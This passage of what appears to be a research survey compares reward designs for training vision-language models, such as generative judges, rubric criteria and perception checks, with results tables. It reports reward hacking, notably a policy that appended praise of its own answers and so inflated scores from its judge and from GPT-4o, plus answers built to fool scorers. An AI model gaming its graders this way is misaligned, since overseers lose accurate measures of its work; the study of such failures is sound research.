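|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 97.1 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| Scalar reward model | 101.7 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Generative judge, untrained | 109.1 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| Generative judge, trained by imitation | 103.5 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Generative judge, trained by reinforcement learning | 113.7 | 72.9 | 71.9 |

With the untrained judge, the policy gained 12 points on LLaVA-Bench and lost two to three points on the tests of visual skills. This is consistent with the policy learning to write answers that judges score highly without getting better at reading images. With the judge trained by reinforcement learning, the policy improved on all three scores, so training on a generative judge doesn't necessarily lower visual scores. Five of the seven benchmarks measure helpfulness, two measure safety, and none is designed to measure hallucination.

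Zhou and colleagues also deliberately overtrained a judge and a policy, making five passes through the data instead of two. The policy began adding long passages praising its own answers. In the mug example, it might write, "There are four mugs. This answer is precise, complete and carefully checked." GPT-4o, which compared the answers in the evaluation, often repeated the praise and gave these answers very high scores. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the praise, the answers scored below those of a normally trained policy.

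The researchers suspect that the extra training made the judge worse at reading text in images, so it relied more on the policy's claims. They didn't test this explanation, and it can't account for why GPT-4o, which had no such training, accepted the praise too.

In image captioning, the effect depended on the judge. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on the verdicts of UnifiedReward-2.0, a model trained to judge, made captions too short. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the policy wrote long passages that were only weakly grounded in the image, which is close to what a preference for ungrounded detail would produce.

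*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) measures hallucination most directly. Its policy, based on Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote eight captions for each of 10,000 images, and Gemini 3 Pro scored each caption from 0 to 10. In one version the judge had a reference caption, and in the other it had only the image. The researchers then counted false claims and missing facts on 160 images with human-written captions.

False claims fell quickly during training, but missing facts rose substantially and the captions became much shorter. Both effects were stronger when the judge had no reference caption. The policy had learned to avoid mistakes by saying less. Gemini 3 Pro both judged the captions during training and counted the errors in the test, so any false claims it consistently missed would have gone undetected in both. It had human captions to compare with when counting, which makes the rise in missing facts more reliable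 than the fall in false claims.

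## Can rewards be designed so that a policy gains less from ungrounded answers?

Like *ClaimDiff-RL*, earlier work gave the judge reference captions. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a scalar reward model on 10,000 human comparisons and found that it sometimes missed false statements in the policy's answers. They therefore added text about the image, usually five human-written captions, to the reward model's input, both in training and when it scored answers. They also subtracted reward for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

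The table shows the results for a seven-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHalBench (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Then RLHF with the ordinary reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Then Factually Augmented RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 |

With the ordinary reward model, the policy wrote longer answers and scored higher on open-ended questions but did not improve on hallucination. The full method improved both scores. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the two penalties. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHalBench.

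Captions are also incomplete. All five could mention mugs on a table but not how many there are. Later methods use more specific information. In *RLHF-V* (2024), the policy learned directly from people's corrections, with extra weight on the corrected parts. Several newer reinforcement learning methods use a list of criteria for each image and question.

### Writing the criteria in advance

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* calls its method RLR3. It works in five steps:

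1. Before training, several strong models read the question, the image and a reference answer, and each proposes criteria. A further step merges their lists and keeps what most of them included. Each criterion has a weight and is either essential or additional.
2. During training, a text-only language model reads the policy's answer. If a program can check a criterion, the model extracts the relevant value from the answer without knowing the right one.
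3. The program compares this value with the target by a fixed rule. There are rules for numbers, text, times, lists and positions in the image.
4. For the other criteria, the same text-only model acts as a judge. It compares the answer with a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. It drops to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them.

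For the mug photograph, the essential criterion might be the number of mugs (weight 0.75), and an additional criterion might be their colours (weight 0.25).

| Answer | Number | Colours | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three mugs." | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| "Three mugs: blue, white and green." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Three mugs, with steam rising from one." | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| "Four mugs: blue, white, green and red." | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
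| The long description with four mugs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier GRPO example, a lazy judge gave the two correct answers an advantage of −1 and the two wrong ones +1. These criteria reverse the signs. The invented steam no longer raises the reward, but it doesn't lower it either.

The developers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and averaged its accuracy over 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5% before training. Rewarding only final answers raised this to 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4%, depending on the dataset, and RLR3 raised it to 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2%. On a counting test, RLR3's lead over final-answer training was 5.9 points with one dataset but only 0.6 with another. For each run, the developers reported the checkpoint with the best average on these benchmarks, so the averages after training are probably a little high. The benchmarks also measure the accuracy of final answers,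 so they don't show whether the policy invented fewer details.

### Why RLR3 hides the image from the judge

Most of the judges discussed so far fail by relying too little on the image. RLR3 describes the opposite risk, that a judge relies on the image too much. For example, a judge that sees three mugs may give credit for the right count even if the answer never states one.

To test this, they prepared 250 answers of each of several bad types and measured how often the scoring model gave undeserved credit. The table shows these rates as percentages.

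| Scoring method | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| With the image visible | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| With the target values visible | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| Without fixed rules | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

On ordinary answers, all four methods were about 95% accurate. Showing the judge the image made the most difference when the answer had no conclusion, as the developers expected, but the effect was small. The test compared scores on prepared answers, not policies trained with and without the image visible to the judge.

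The fixed rules helped in one example, where the question was which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The answer described a "main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. A judge gave it full credit because the description fitted. The extractor found no name to copy, so the program gave it zero.

Hiding the image from the judge moves the task of reading it to the models that write the criteria. If they misread the photograph, RLR3 scores every answer to that question against the same mistake. The models' check against the reference answer would catch a wrong number of mugs, but not a wrong colour that the reference doesn't mention. The developers acknowledge that poor criteria can limit the method, especially when they leave out visual details needed for the solution.

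### Three other sources of visual checks

Other designs get their checks from different sources. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts them from a model's own successful solutions. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) has Gemini 3 Pro write them. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes PEARL, which asks the policy separate questions about the image. The table compares each design's average accuracy, in per cent, with that of training on final answers alone.

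| Design | Policy | Tests | Final answers only | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5, mixed reasoning | 53.8 | 55.3 |
| V-Rubrics | Qwen3-VL-8B | 4, general and academic | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| V-Rubrics | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7, mathematics, charts and logic | 61.9 | 62.5 |
| PEARL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6, mathematics and logic | 44.2 | 47.9 |

AutoRubric first has a lightly trained model write eight solutions to each training problem. If more than three reach the right answer, a text-only model compares those solutions and turns the steps they share into checkpoints, about 3.5 per problem. This produced checkpoints for 67% of the problems. During training, another text-only model identifies which checkpoints an answer contains, and the reward combines the share it finds with the correctness of the final answer.

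The benefit is clearer on Jia and colleagues' strict accuracy measure, which counts a right answer only if it agrees with the reasoning before it. AutoRubric scored 53.2%, compared with 47.1% for training on final answers and 49.4% for training with a judge but no checkpoints. Of the 6.2-point gain over final-answer training, 1.5 points came from more right answers and 4.7 from a drop in right answers that contradicted their reasoning. But an answer can agree with its reasoning without either matching the image.

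The checkpoints can also preserve a model's mistakes. Suppose the model counts the three mugs correctly in every solution but always calls the green one black. The claim that this mug is black could then become a checkpoint, and the policy would earn reward for repeating the error. The model that writes the checkpoints can't detect the error because it isn't given the photograph. Checking them also makes each training step take about 40% longer.

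V-Rubrics uses Gemini 3 Pro to write roughly seven criteria for each of 50,248 examples, based on the image, the question and a reference answer. Of the criteria, 59% concern what the image shows. Some criteria describe mistakes, such as claiming that steam is rising from a mug, and an answer that makes one loses its credit for the final answer and the other criteria. As in RLR3, the model that applies the criteria isn't given the image.

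V-Rubrics gives credit to parts of an answer. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t=\alpha\,z(R_{\text{ans}})+(1-\alpha)\sum_j \rho_j\,z(s_j)\,M_{j,t}$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $s_j$ is defined the same way for criterion $j$, which has weight $\rho_j$. The function $z$ is GRPO's usual normalization within the group, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. $M_{j,t}$ is 1 up to the end of the sentence that supports the verdict on criterion $j$, and 0 after it.

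Suppose the policy writes, "There are three mugs. Steam is rising from one of them." The credit for the right count stops after the first sentence, so it doesn't reinforce the second. If the sentence about steam came first, the credit for the count would reinforce both. The credit for the final answer covers the whole response in either order.

Most of the gain came from using the criteria at all, rather than from giving credit for parts of an answer. On the first set of tests, accuracy was 67.7% when the criteria contributed to one score for the whole answer and 68.0% with credit for parts. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.6% before any of this training. Imitation training lowered its accuracy to 64.9% before reinforcement learning, so the full procedure gained only 0.4 points. On the second set, it gained 3.9 points. Tian and colleagues note that the judge and the policy belong to the same model family,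 which may bias the reward.

**PEARL.** GPT-4.1 writes several simple questions about each image, with answers that a program can check. For a problem about how much coffee the mugs hold, one question might be how many mugs there are. The policy answers the list five times, and $\bar R_p$ is the share of its answers that are right. If $\bar R_p$ is zero, PEARL skips training on the main problem. Otherwise, it multiplies the advantage of every solution by

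$$\min(\bar R_p,\;0.5)$$

The policy also earns a reward for the visual questions themselves.

The paper describes this as a gate that the policy must pass, but one right answer is enough to pass it. With two questions and five attempts, one right answer out of ten gives a factor of 0.1, and five or more give the maximum of 0.5. PEARL trains the policy to see better and puts less weight on problems whose images the policy can't read, but it doesn't favour grounded solutions, because the factor is the same for every solution to a problem. If one solution counts three mugs and another reaches the right total by two mistakes that cancel, PEARL rewards both equally.

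Better perception seems to explain much of the gain. Without the reward for the visual questions, the seven-billion-parameter policy averaged 44.8%, barely above ordinary GRPO's 44.2%. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the policy's mistakes on one benchmark, they found that ordinary GRPO had reduced reasoning errors but left perceptual errors almost unchanged, while PEARL had reduced both. A longer list of questions based on a detailed description of the image did worse, at 45.5%, than questions tied to the problem, at 47.9%. The abstract reports a gain of 6.6 points over GRPO on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, but the paper's detailed results show a gain of 4.4.

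### Six rewards that left a shortcut in place

A reward can also fail to change which source of information a model uses. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) studied models that take images and sound as input. If such a model is asked whether a clip contains the sound of a cello, it can answer from a picture of a cello and usually be right.

To separate the two sources, they took two clips with different answers and combined each image with each sound. Let $m_{uv}$ be the model's preference for "yes" over "no", measured as a difference in log-probability, with the image from clip $u$ and the sound from clip $v$. If clip $o$ contains the sound and clip $x$ doesn't, the effects of the sound and the image are

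$$E_A=\tfrac12\big[(m_{oo}-m_{ox})+(m_{xo}-m_{xx})\big],\qquad E_V=\tfrac12\big[(m_{oo}-m_{xo})+(m_{ox}-m_{xx})\big]$$

and the Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total:

$$\text{SI}=\frac{|E_V|}{|E_A|+|E_V|}$$

Suppose the preference is +2 when both sources come from the cello clip, −2 when neither does, and 0 for the two mixed clips. Both effects are then 2, and the index is 0.5. For a question about sound, the index should be 0, but the models started at about 0.5.

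Ma and Lin then trained them with GRPO for 1,000 steps in six ways. All six rewarded right answers and the correct format.

| Addition to the basic reward | Change in the index |
|---|---|
| A judge grades the policy's description of the clip | +0.019 |
| A judge without the clip answers better with the description | −0.002 |
| That judge and the policy both answer correctly | +0.005 |
| A judge decides whether the description is grounded and sufficient | inconclusive |
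| Nothing | +0.003 |
| Nothing, but with recombined clips in the training data | −0.021 |

None of the rewards removed the shortcut. The first three judge-based rewards even increased the image's effect on the answer. The second and third also increased the sound's effect, so the index hardly changed for those two.

The first reward gave equal weight to the descriptions of the image and the sound, but the judge awarded the score for the image about three times as often. The policy could therefore get more reward by describing the image, even when the question was about the sound.

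Ma and Lin also considered rewarding an answer only if the model's preference reversed when the sound changed and stayed the same when the image changed. They checked four responses to each of 179 prompts, and all would have earned zero. That would leave GRPO nothing to learn from, so they never trained with this reward. Changing the sound has little effect because, once the policy has written that it hears a cello, its final answer depends mostly on those words. Osaka and colleagues found something similar when they blocked the image after a model had written down the relevant colours.

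Supervised training on the recombined clips, where the sound determines the right answer to questions about sound, did reduce the index, from 0.559 to 0.224 on new questions. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement. In these clips, the image no longer predicts the answer, much as the text can't predict it in *mDPO*'s image comparisons. Adding the same clips to GRPO had less than a tenth of the effect, so the training method also mattered. The six runs were short, and Ma and Lin measured their effect on the index only with musical clips, so longer training or other test material might give different results.

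### A judge that can be swayed or criteria that can be wrong

A judge that sees the photograph can, in principle, catch any false claim, including one that nobody expected. But it has to read the answer to do so, and the answer can sway it. The policy's answer can't influence criteria written in advance, so the target remains three mugs however confidently the policy writes "four mugs".

Wrong criteria may also do less damage than a consistent bias. Suppose the criteria list the wrong object count for 5% of photographs. Training then favours a wrong count for those photographs and the right one for the other 95%. A judge that always prefers detail pushes the policy towards more detail on every photograph. This comparison assumes that the mistakes in the criteria are scattered. If the counts are regularly wrong for partly hidden objects, the policy can learn to make the same mistake.

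Missing criteria are harder to deal with. None of the four newer designs would reliably penalise the invented steam. V-Rubrics would do so only if Gemini had listed the steam as a pitfall, and the others have no general penalty for false claims.

Lists can even encourage guessing. In the RLR3 example, the right colours are worth 0.25, and wrong colours score the same as no colours at all. If the policy has a probability $p$ of guessing them correctly, mentioning them raises its expected reward by $0.25p$, so guessing always pays. With a penalty of 0.25 for wrong colours, the change would be

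$$0.25p-0.25(1-p)=0.5p-0.25$$

and guessing would pay only if the policy was right more than half the time. Such a penalty needs a reliable way to identify false claims, and the keyword checks that Yao and colleagues tested show how a crude one can fail. A penalty that is too high can also teach the policy to leave out true details, as happened in *ClaimDiff-RL*.

The two approaches could be combined, with fixed criteria covering the facts that the question asks for and a judge with the image checking whatever else the answer claims. That judge could write its checks after reading the answers, as DeltaRubric does, so that they include the steam. It might still accept the steam because the answer mentions it. But if a wrong count reduces the whole reward to zero, as in RLR3, the answer with four mugs could not score higher than "Three mugs," however convincing its details are.
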